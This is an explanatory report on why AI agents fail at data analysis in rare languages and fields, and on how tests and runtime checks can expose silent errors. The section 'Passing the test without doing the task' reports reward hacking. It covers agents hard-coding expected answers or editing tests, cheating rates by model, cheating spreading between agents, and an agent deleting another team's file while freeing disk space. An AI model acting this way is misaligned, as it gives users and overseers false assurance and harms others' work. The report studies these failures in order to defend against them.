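These checks can detect a conclusion that is unstable or unrelated to the data, but a consistent mistake can pass both. An agent that leaves out the same 184 eyes in every run would still find real relationships in the remaining 5,794 and none after shuffling. To catch that mistake, someone has to read the line of code that selects the eyes or compare the count with a figure from another source.

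## Why does performance fall in rare languages, libraries and fields?

Models write much worse code in programming languages that were scarce in their training data, even on the same problems. Agents can make up most of that loss by reading a manual and running a compiler, though they use more tokens. Scores also differ between scientific fields, but the evidence that rarity causes those differences is weak. Some errors occur because the model doesn't know unpublished facts about a dataset, which it can't learn from training.

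### Five causes

The *long tail* consists of the many languages, libraries, file formats and fields that each appear rarely in training data. Agents fail there for several reasons, and only some of these failures produce an error message.

| Cause | Example | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | The model writes invalid syntax in a new language | Yes |
| An interface that changed after training | The program calls a function that the library has removed | Yes, but often not if only a default changed |
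| A name that means something else in a commoner language or library | The program uses MoonBit's `Array` as if it were Python's | Often |
| A convention that the data files don't record | The program compares two kinds of climate data that don't match | No |
| Data whose meaning only its owners know | The program reads the code 9 as nine children | No |

Version 2.0 of pandas, Python's main library for tables, removed the `append` function in 2023. A program that still calls it stops with an error, which an agent can fix. A changed default setting is harder to notice. The k-means function in the scikit-learn library sorts records into groups. Up to version 1.3, it tried ten starting points by default and kept the best result. Since version 1.4, it has normally tried only one. The same line of code runs in both versions but may return different groups, so an agent should check which version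 it is using and read that version's documentation.

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, found some type names confusing when they translated Python problems into MoonBit, a language whose compiler came out in December 2024. MoonBit's `Array` corresponds to a Python list, and a Python array corresponds to MoonBit's `FixedArray`, so a model that relies on its knowledge of Python will tend to choose the wrong type.

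*From FAIR to AWARE* gives an example of a missing convention. An agent wanted to measure future warming, so it took a climate model's projection and subtracted a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a different model. The result is

$$\text{projected warming} + \text{the climate model's bias relative to the reanalysis}.$$

If the climate model projects 2 degrees of warming but simulates temperatures 1 degree too high, the agent reports 3 degrees. Climate scientists avoid this error by subtracting the same model's simulation of the past. Neither file contained a warning against the agent's subtraction, and only a later review caught the mistake.

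As an example of local meaning, suppose a survey office enters 9 for the number of children when a family doesn't answer. If 95 families answer with an average of two children and five don't answer, a program that averages the column gets 2.35 instead of 2.

### The same problems in nine languages

Giagnorio and colleagues translated 227 hard programming problems into nine languages and gave them to GPT-4o, o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The models had no documentation and could not run their code. The table shows the range of success rates across the four models and the number of public GitHub projects in each language.

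| Language | GitHub projects | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70% to 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% to 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40% to 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55% to 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27% to 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45% to 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28% to 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0% to 1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% |

The problems were the same in every language, so harder tasks can't explain the sharp drop in performance at the bottom of the table. Factors other than the amount of public code also matter. Across these problems and two easier sets, the models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although R has nearly twice as many projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. Resemblance to other languages also helped a little in the new languages. For instance, models could write a MoonBit function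 for the volume of a cube because the line `return l * l * l` is valid in many languages.

About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. The share was typically below 10% in better-known languages, except Java, where it was about 30%. A compiler would have reported these errors, so the results are probably a poor guide to how an agent that can run one would perform. The models are also old, and the training data for the two OpenAI models ended in October 2023, before Gleam or MoonBit had a stable release.

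### Teaching a model the language

Of the remedies Giagnorio and colleagues tried, the one that needed the fewest resources was to put five similar functions from public code into the prompt. This raised o3-mini's score on the hard MoonBit problems from 1% to 12%. It barely helped in Gleam, where GPT-4o's score rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. Adding relevant passages from the official documentation worked slightly less well overall, perhaps because models learn a grammar more easily from examples than from explanations.

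The other remedies change the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. *Fine-tuning* continued training on functions paired with descriptions of what they do. *Further pre-training* used whole code files and documentation, which provided far more text (28.3 million tokens for Gleam, compared with 3.6 million for fine-tuning).

Further pre-training has a drawback. It can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to a *base model*, the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow them. They then added that ability back with arithmetic:

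$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base, trained on the language}} + (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

The difference in brackets is the change that the developer's instruction training made to the weights. Adding it takes almost no computing power, but all three models must have the same architecture.

| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, hard problems | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
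| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus the weight difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

With the full treatment, a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 22% in Gleam and 20% in MoonBit, outscoring a fine-tuned Qwen 3 four times its size. The best result is still less than half of the 71% the same model scored in Python. A company with its own programming language could apply the same treatment using a downloadable model and its existing code.

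### Agents with a manual and a compiler

An agent can learn some of a language while it works. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* with Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024. The agent had up to 15 turns to search the manual, look up data types, run code and submit its program to a few public tests. Separate hidden tests decided whether the final program was correct.

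On 155 short problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 3% with no help and 63% as an agent. Qwen3-Max's score rose from 8% to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 45% to 82%. Qwen3-Max scored only 54% when it had the manual but couldn't run or submit code, so it needed both the manual and the ability to run and submit code to reach 74%. Removing the search tool also lowered its score to 54%.

Shen and colleagues compared the agents with a smaller model that other researchers had trained to translate Java into Cangjie. The smaller model's programs compiled 85% of the time but were correct only 61% of the time, so more than a quarter of those that compiled were wrong. The Claude agent's programs compiled 84% of the time and were correct 76% of the time. Training a model on a rare language may therefore remove syntax errors faster than mistakes that produce no error message.

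Agents' scores differ much more in unfamiliar programming languages than in familiar ones. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents simple tasks in four languages that programmers invented mostly as puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. The table compares the results with the scores that the agents' developers reported on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects.

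| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four puzzle languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing esoteric languages directly. On one task, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

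Describing the method to Sonnet 4.6 didn't help. It still solved 12 of the 80 problems, but it solved 64 when given a small library of working Python helper functions. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the library. Providing such a library is similar to having ordinary code write obscure syntax from typed fields. The Sonnet result suggests that a team with an unusual internal language should give its agents working code as well as advice.

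These languages have public documentation and some public code, so the models may have seen them in training. The results still show that today's better agents can handle very unfamiliar syntax when they can test their work.

In moderately rare languages, the main effect may be that agents cost more to run. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, ran five models on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Accuracy changed little between languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. But for the same problem, OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as Python. Qwen typically had a correct program on its first turn in Python but not until its sixth in OCaml. Some agents wrote a Python version first.

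Wu and colleagues let the agents see every test, so an agent could keep working until its program was right. Analysts usually don't have such tests, so an agent that masters the syntax of a rare statistics package may still choose the wrong option.

### Packages that don't exist

Models also invent the names of packages, the bundles of code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues first measured this on a large scale, testing 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

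Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, had a rate of 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for a large open model. The lowest rate has not improved, since GPT-4 Turbo also had a rate of 3.6% in the original study.

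The models answered once, with little or no extended reasoning, and could not try to install anything. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right name. But if someone has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and may run an attacker's code. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one package.

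So far, it seems uncommon for anyone to register the package names that models invent. About 1% of the invented names appeared on a registry within six months, and Churilov found no sign that publishing a list of them sped up registration. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

Limiting an agent to a list of approved packages is safer than checking that each package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that small local models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, which would pass an existence check. Most data analysis needs only a few dozen packages, so the list can be short.

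The checks can also mistake a correct import for an invented one, because the name a program imports may differ from the name of the package. For example, Python programs import the image library OpenCV as `cv2`, but its package is `opencv-python`. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted 26 correct imports of this kind as names that every model had invented.

### Are some sciences harder for agents?

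*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 tasks built from papers in Nature's family of journals. The agent receives the data and the problem but not the paper's method, and it has four hours and no web search. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the paper's result on the paper's own measure in 47.8% of tasks.

The table shows the median matching rate across ten of the agents, and the highest rate at which any of the 12 models beat the published score by more than 10%. The number of tasks in each field can be worked out from the published percentages.

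| Field | Tasks | Matched the paper (median) | Beat it by over 10% (best model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Cell biology | 31 | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 7.1% |

The order of the fields by performance was nearly the same for all ten agents, with correlations of 0.71 to 1.00 between each agent's ranking and the overall one. This is weaker evidence of real differences between fields than it looks, because the agents all did the same tasks. If three of the five relational reasoning tasks happened to be easy, that field would come out on top for every agent. With so few tasks, an observed success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The order also depends on the measure,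 since no model beat a relational reasoning paper by more than 10%.

The published scores are also harder to match in some fields than in others. If earlier researchers had already improved a method almost as far as it can go, an agent will find its score harder to match than one from a first attempt at a new problem. Giagnorio and colleagues could translate a problem from Python into Gleam without changing its difficulty. A protein biology problem can't be translated into a medical one in the same way, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate when comparing fields.

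Of the runs that fell short, 45.1% used the wrong method, 24.4% ran out of time or computing power, and only 3.1% misunderstood the task. Models could choose poor methods because they saw too little of a field in training. Agents matched the paper 37.7% of the time when they used the same broad type of method as its authors, compared with 29.6% when they didn't. But a field whose methods need days of computing would be hard in a four-hour test even if the model knew the field well.

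*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested whether agents can repair scientific software, using 119 tasks from 20 fields. In one task, a program that reads simulations of atoms has to convert stress into the virial, which is stress multiplied by volume, with a sign that depends on the convention. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing all the hidden tests on 47.9% of tasks, although it averaged 96.6% on the tests it could see. Six of the fields have only one task, so the results can't show which sciences are harder.

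Researchers classified 639 failures across eight agents, which helps to separate missing knowledge from other problems. In 28% of the failures, the agent had the science wrong, and in 24% it handled the visible case but didn't apply the same principle to others. The remaining 48% were incomplete or superficial repairs, which also happen in ordinary software.

Missing knowledge may not be the main obstacle, because supplying it did not clearly help. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 91 tasks with and without scientific explanations and advice. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 16.5% of the tasks without this guidance and 23.1% with it, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 36.3% to 31.9%. Both changes could be due to chance. Sol solved eight tasks only with the guidance and 12 only without it, and in some cases it seems to have accepted the supplied explanation too early instead of investigating.

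A language's rarity clearly affects performance, but much of the difference between fields probably comes from the tasks themselves. The gap between statistics and chemistry in OSWorld-Science suggests that the interface matters too.

### Will better models close the gap?

There is a good case that stronger models will close much of the gap. GPT-5.4 could write Brainfuck almost perfectly with a local interpreter, and the top score on Terminal-Bench-Science more than doubled in three months. Stronger models read documentation better, recover from more errors and need fewer special tools. The rate of invented packages has stayed flat, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because Churilov didn't test the strongest models or let the tested models check their answers.

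*From FAIR to AWARE*, by a group of Earth scientists, argues that training cannot supply knowledge that does not exist in any form a model can read, such as a defect in one version of a simulation or an unpublished rule for separating land from sea. The scientists want data producers to publish these facts with the data, along with a tested program for loading the files and a label listing which comparisons are valid. They accept that better models will make some of their proposals unnecessary.

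In a hydrology study by Zhou, Qian and Leung, an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins but did not weight each grid cell by how much of it is land. The figure still looked right, and the values were within a few percent of the correct ones. When the same models could use only validated tools, success on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82% across seven tasks.

But the agent had received the information it needed, and had even found the variable for the area of each cell without using it. A more careful model could avoid that mistake. A better model could also know not to subtract a reanalysis from a projection, since avoiding this is standard practice in climate science. These cases are good reasons to use validated tools, but they don't show that many of the errors come from a lack of unpublished knowledge.

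For facts that really are unpublished, the objection holds. Take the survey that uses 9 for a missing answer. A good model might notice that many families have 9 children and none has 7 or 8, and ask about it. If the data fit both meanings equally well, the model can only guess from what other offices do. When a share $q$ of such offices use 9 for a missing answer, the best possible guess is right with probability

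$$\max(q,\,1-q).$$

If $q$ is 80%, even a perfect model is wrong for one office in five unless someone tells it what the code means. One line of documentation would solve this problem for every model, including small and cheap ones. A short description of codes and units helped considerably in Necula's Eurostat test.

Nobody has measured how many silent errors come from missing facts and how many from facts that the agent ignored. *From FAIR to AWARE* proposes an experiment that could measure this by giving the same agent, with the same tools, new tasks on ordinary data and on fully documented data. Much of the documentation still has to be written. The paper cites a survey of 4,041 papers that describe datasets, of which only 8% stated the limits on how far the data generalise. To make the data at one climate archive searchable in plain language, people had to rewrite 1,768 short descriptions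 and infer some of the meanings themselves.

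## What can tests establish about analysis code?

Tests can catch many silent errors, including some in programs whose correct answer nobody knows. But a test compares a program with somebody's idea of what the program should do, so passing it can't show that the idea was right. This matters most when a model writes a program and then writes the tests from it, because the program's mistakes often end up in the tests as expected results.

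### The oracle problem

An *oracle* is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Someone testing a program that sorts names can look at the result and see whether it is in order. Analysis code rarely has such an oracle, because people run an analysis to find out something they don't know. *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) describes this difficulty. If an agent calculates that national unemployment is 4.6%, for example, the user usually has no correct figure to compare it with.

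Weyuker suggested running the program on simplified data with known answers, or comparing its output with that of an independently written program. Both methods are still in use, and researchers have since added others that don't require knowing the right answer.

### Is science harder to check than software?

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents' success in software does not carry over to biology and other empirical sciences. A coding agent can quickly rule out faulty programs by running them against tests and a specification. A data-analysis agent can change how it cleans the data or which statistical model it fits, but it still has only the same observations. Fa and Culjak argue that only new experiments can rule out competing explanations, and that further analysis without them mostly adds to the list of plausible ones.

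To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068) for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. The other agent's estimate was almost exactly zero.

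The two results conflict less than they seem to. The agent looking for no correlation reported its estimate per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the other agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out such a small association. The experiment shows that an agent can hide a weak association by choosing a less precise analysis, but it does not show that the survey supports two opposite conclusions.

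Software tests can also pass programs that behave differently from one another. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on agents' repairs to Python projects that passed the tests in SWE-bench. Nearly a third of those repairs behave differently from the developers' own fix, though some of the differences may be harmless.

In several scientific fields, results can be checked against a reference or a later outcome. Radiation simulations can be compared with reference simulations, as in PHITSBench, and predictions of flight delays can be compared with the next year's flights. Fa and Culjak's argument is strongest for causal claims that rest on one set of observations. Even there, tests can help establish that the code computes the intended estimand. But a program can correctly calculate the association between vitamin D and depression without establishing whether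 vitamin D affects depression.

Fa and Culjak want agents to put their effort into trying to refute a claim, since that now takes as little work as the analysis itself. They expect the problem to ease once agents can run experiments in automated laboratories.

### Worked cases

The main kinds of test differ in what somebody has to know before using them.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
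|---|---|---|
| Worked cases | Small inputs with answers calculated by hand | Mistakes that those inputs don't trigger |
| Property-based tests | A statement that holds for every correct result | Wrong results for which the statement also holds |
| Metamorphic tests | A change to the input with a known effect on the output | Mistakes that don't disturb that effect |
| Second implementation | Another program that computes the same quantity | Mistakes that both programs share |
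| Simulated data | A way to generate data with a chosen effect | Problems in the real data that the simulation lacks |
| Planted errors | An existing set of tests to assess | Kinds of mistake that nobody planted |

It is easy to write a worked case that misses a mistake. Suppose someone tests the unemployment program on two regions that each have a labour force of 10,000, with rates of 10% and 4%. The right answer is 7%. The faulty program takes a plain average of the two rates, so it also gives 7% and passes, because a plain average is correct when the labour forces are equal. Using labour forces of different sizes would expose the mistake.

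A small set of tests will also miss most rare mistakes. If a mistake affects a share $q$ of possible inputs and the tester picks $n$ inputs at random, the chance that every test misses it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

Eight tests miss a mistake that affects 1% of inputs 92% of the time, whereas 700 tests miss it only 0.1% of the time.

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues used a system called EvalPlus to measure the consequences of having too few tests. They generated about 80 times as many tests for the 164 problems that OpenAI had written to test the original Codex. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of the programs that had counted as correct were wrong. They also found defects in the original reference solutions to 18 of the problems. Those models are long out of date, but wrong programs from any model can pass when there are only a few tests.

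By the same formula, if $n$ randomly chosen tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about $3/n$ of such inputs. Knight and Leveson's student programs each had to pass 200 tests, which at that confidence level rules out failure rates above about 1.5%. All the failures they later found are compatible with that limit. Even a low failure rate may not reassure an analyst much, because the program has to work on one particular dataset, which may contain the rare case that makes it fail.

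### Properties that every correct answer has

In *property-based testing*, the tester states a property that every correct result must have, and software generates many inputs to look for one where the result lacks it. For example, a national unemployment rate must lie between the lowest and highest regional rates. This property would catch a program that confused 4% with 0.04%, but not the faulty program in the example, because a plain average of the regional rates always lies in that range too.

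A stronger test checks that the national unemployment rate times the total labour force equals the number of unemployed people. The faulty program fails this test, but anyone who thought of it would probably have weighted the rates by labour force when writing the program.

Finding useful properties is the hard part, and models can now do some of it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 propose and test properties of 100 Python packages. One property was that samples from the Wald distribution, which describes only positive quantities, should never be negative. NumPy sometimes returned negative samples because of a numerical precision error, and its maintainers accepted a fix. Before the fix, a simulation could have used these impossible values without any error message.

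The agent wrote 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the more promising ones by hand and judged 56% to be valid. In one report, the agent flagged a function for the date of Easter because it returned days that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a report was valid, so people can disagree about what the code should do even when a property test fails.

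### How the answer should change

People who don't know the right answer often know how a change in the data should affect it. *Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen proposed in 1998 according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), uses this knowledge. The tester transforms an input to make a second one, runs the program on both, and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship (*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026).

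In the unemployment example, splitting region B into two equal halves creates no jobs and destroys none, so the national rate must stay the same. If `national_rate` is the agent's program, the test takes four lines:

```python
before = national_rate(df)
half = df[df["region"] == "B"].assign(labour_force=45000)
after = national_rate(pd.concat([df[df["region"] == "A"], half, half]))
assert abs(after - before) < 1e-9
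```

The correct program gives 4.6% both times, because the two halves contribute 1,800 unemployed people each, which adds up to the same 3,600 as before. The faulty program's answer falls from 7% to 6%, because it now averages 10%, 4% and 4%. The last line therefore stops with an error, and the tester has found a silent mistake without knowing that the true rate is 4.6%.

The choice of change matters. Doubling every region's labour force should also leave the national rate alone, but the faulty program passes that test because it never uses the labour force. Splitting a region works because a plain average depends on the number of rows. With $K$ regions, splitting one whose rate is $r_j$ moves the plain average by

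$$\frac{r_j - \bar r}{K+1},$$

which is $(4-7)/3 = -1$ percentage point here. If a file had 3,000 counties with an average rate of 7%, splitting a single county with a rate of 4% would move the average by only 0.001 points, and the test would miss this if the program rounded its answer. Splitting a thousand such counties would move it by 0.75 points.

Other mistakes pass the splitting test whatever the size of the file. Suppose region A has 40,000 inhabitants and region B has 120,000, and a program weights their unemployment rates by population instead of labour force. It gets 5.5% both before and after the split, as long as the population is split too. Altering only the population column exposes this mistake, because that shouldn't affect an unemployment rate.

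The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that someone has to think of correct relationships. In some fields, mathematical theory supplies them. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests programs that language models write to find the cheapest or most profitable plan, such as how many vans to hire for a set of deliveries. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, because the old plan is still available. If nobody orders any deliveries, the cheapest plan should normally cost nothing.

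Li and Hai proved that a program that uses every number in its stated role will pass all of their main tests. The tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method, which required the answer to change by at least 5% when a number changed a lot, flagged 54.9% of the same models. A correct answer may not change at all if, for example, more vans are added to a plan that uses only half of those available.

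The tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error. Changing one number at a time cannot reveal some of the remaining errors. For example, if a program consistently treats a price in dollars as a price in cents, the total still rises when the price rises. Swapping two similar items, with all their numbers, can sometimes reveal the inconsistency.

The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on knowing what role each number plays. In realistic use, a language model extracts these roles from the problem description and can get them wrong. Among flagged programs that had produced the right optimal value, only 23.2% of the flags came from real defects. An extra consistency check later removed most of the false alarms.

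### A second program

Comparing two programs does not require knowing how the answer should behave. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey, describes a tool that runs the same tests on two generations of a library for reading JSON. If a test fails only on the newer one, the tool reports a possible bug for a person to review. An analyst can similarly repeat a calculation in another statistics package and compare the results.

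A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes neither is. For example, the standard deviation of the two regional rates is 3.0 points in NumPy and 4.2 in pandas, because by default NumPy divides by the number of values and pandas divides by one less. An analyst who finds this difference learns that the request didn't specify which formula to use. Separately written programs often share mistakes, which weakens their agreement as evidence that they are correct.

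### Data with a known effect

An analyst can also invent data, choose the true effect, and see whether the program recovers it. Suppose that half of a simulated population exercises, that exercise lowers depression scores by 2 points, and that a vitamin supplement has no effect. If 60% of the people who exercise take the supplement and only 20% of the others do, then 75% of supplement users exercise, compared with a third of non-users. A program that compares users with non-users will report that the supplement lowers scores by about 0.83 points. One that compares people with the same exercise habits will correctly find no effect.

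Repeating the simulation also tests the stated uncertainty. Across a thousand simulated datasets, about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain the true effect. If a faulty join copies every row ten times, the estimate doesn't change, so checking estimates alone would miss the mistake. But the intervals become about a third as wide as they should be and contain the true effect only about 46% of the time.

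The shuffled columns that Rewolinski and colleagues gave to their agent are a simple version of this test, with a true effect of zero. But a simulation can contain only the complications its maker thought of. If supplement users in the real survey also earn more, and income affects depression, a program that adjusts only for exercise will pass the simulation and still give a biased answer on the survey. Testing can't answer this part of Fa and Culjak's argument.

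### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures how many planted errors a set of tests can detect. Software makes small changes to a program presumed correct, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a filter, and counts how many of the changed versions fail at least one test. In the unemployment example, replacing every weight with 1 recreates the original mistake. The changed program still passes the worked case with equal regions but fails the splitting test.

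Even mature software can have tests that miss many faults. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted about 60,000 faults in recent changes to three scientific libraries. The projects' own tests caught 59% of the usable faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. Some of the missed faults did not change what the program did, so no test could have caught them. Among faults that at least one test detected, the shares were about 78%, 74% and 21%.

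The researchers chose changes that left some lines untested, and in pandas they looked only at the code for reading and writing files, so these figures don't describe the libraries as a whole. But many analyses use that pandas code to load their data.

### Tests that confirm the mistake

A model that writes tests after reading a program has to work out what the program should do, often mainly from the program itself. Charoosaei and colleagues measured what happens when that program is wrong. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 code with planted faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and asked it for tests of the changed lines. Then they ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

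| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes only on the faulty code (confirms the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the planted fault made an ordinary call to a SciPy function raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. If someone later fixes the function, the test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake. Most tests that confirmed a fault still did so at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

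Common testing tools make this worse by keeping only the tests that pass on the current code. They would have discarded every test in the first row and kept every test in the second. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one would probably flag possible mistakes in the code more often, but no model can distinguish a mistake from an unusual design choice from the code alone.

Giving the model a description of the intended behaviour helps. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Nasir U. (2026) asked models to predict correct outputs from written requirements, without seeing the code or any example outputs. The predictions agreed with the requirements more often than with the program under test, although accuracy varied a lot across models and bugs.

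Shukla and colleagues compared requirements and code as sources of properties to test, using Claude Opus 5 to write property-based tests for 25 applications that coding agents had built. One version of the tester wrote properties from the requirements before it opened the code, and the other was given only the code. Another copy of the model then reviewed the failing tests without knowing which version had written them, and it identified 169 distinct bugs. Both versions found 70 of these, only the version with the requirements found another 56, and only the version without them found the other 43.

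The bugs found only from the requirements were mostly wrong calculations and faulty sequences of steps, while those found from the code alone were more often crashes or bad handling of strange inputs. Wrong calculations are the greater danger in data analysis because they tend to raise no error. A user can therefore get more from an agent's tests by asking for them before the program exists, or by giving the question and the data description to a separate session that never sees the program. On a further set of 365 planted bugs in Python libraries, where both versions had the documentation, the difference was small (88% against 85%), and together they missed only 23 bugs.

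None of this helps if the request is unclear. A model that takes "the unemployment rate" to mean the average of the regional rates will write a test that checks for 7%, whether or not it has seen the code.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test without solving the problem behind it, either by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers or by altering the test. Researchers call this *reward hacking* because developers train agents partly by rewarding work that passes automatic checks, which can reinforce any way of passing them. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes do this even when their instructions forbid it.

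The shortest program that cheats in the unemployment example ignores the file and always returns 0.046. It passes a worked case based on the original two regions, and it passes the splitting test because its output never changes. To catch it, the tester needs to change the input in a way that should change the answer. For example, raising region A's rate by one percentage point should raise the national rate by 0.1 points.

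The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table combines the tracker's figures from early December 2026 with others that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
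| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking at the top is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The measure also covers behavior other than fooling tests. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates therefore don't show how often these models would cheat on an analysis, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to matter when choosing a model.

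Agents can cheat much more often when the instructions draw attention to the test. In experiments with six leading models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject one. Deleting a rejected cheat from a team's shared record is therefore safer than leaving it there with a label.

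The usual defences against code written only to pass the tests are to hide the tests and to stop the agent from editing the test files. Metamorphic and property-based tests have an advantage because software can generate new inputs for every run, so the agent has no fixed list of answers to copy. A user checking an analysis can hold back a few worked cases and run them only after the agent has finished. If the agent sees those results and tries again, the next attempt needs new cases because the old ones are no longer hidden.

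## Can checks and records made during the run expose a wrong analysis?

Software can catch a silent error during a run when an operation conflicts with the data, for example when a program filters on a value that the column doesn't contain. It rarely catches an analysis that consistently uses the wrong data. Records help people find such errors by letting them trace a reported number back to its code and file, but someone still has to compare the code and file with the question.

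### Checking each operation against the data

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a harness that checks an agent's operations before running them. It gives the model eight *typed operations*, each with named fields for its inputs and settings. `Scan` loads a table, `Probe` lists the values in a column, `Query` runs SQL (the standard database query language), `Python` runs other code and `Answer` submits the result. The other three find files, inspect them with shell commands and stack similar tables.

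After each operation, RADAR records what it has found about the table, such as its source file, columns and number of rows. It also records how much of the data each observation covers. Before running a query, it compares the SQL with these records.

Suppose a column called `country` contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE country = 'United States'
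```

A database would run this query and return 0, which looks like a real count. If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, it rejects the query and returns the two values, so the agent can switch to "USA". If the agent has seen only a preview of the table, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might appear in a later row.

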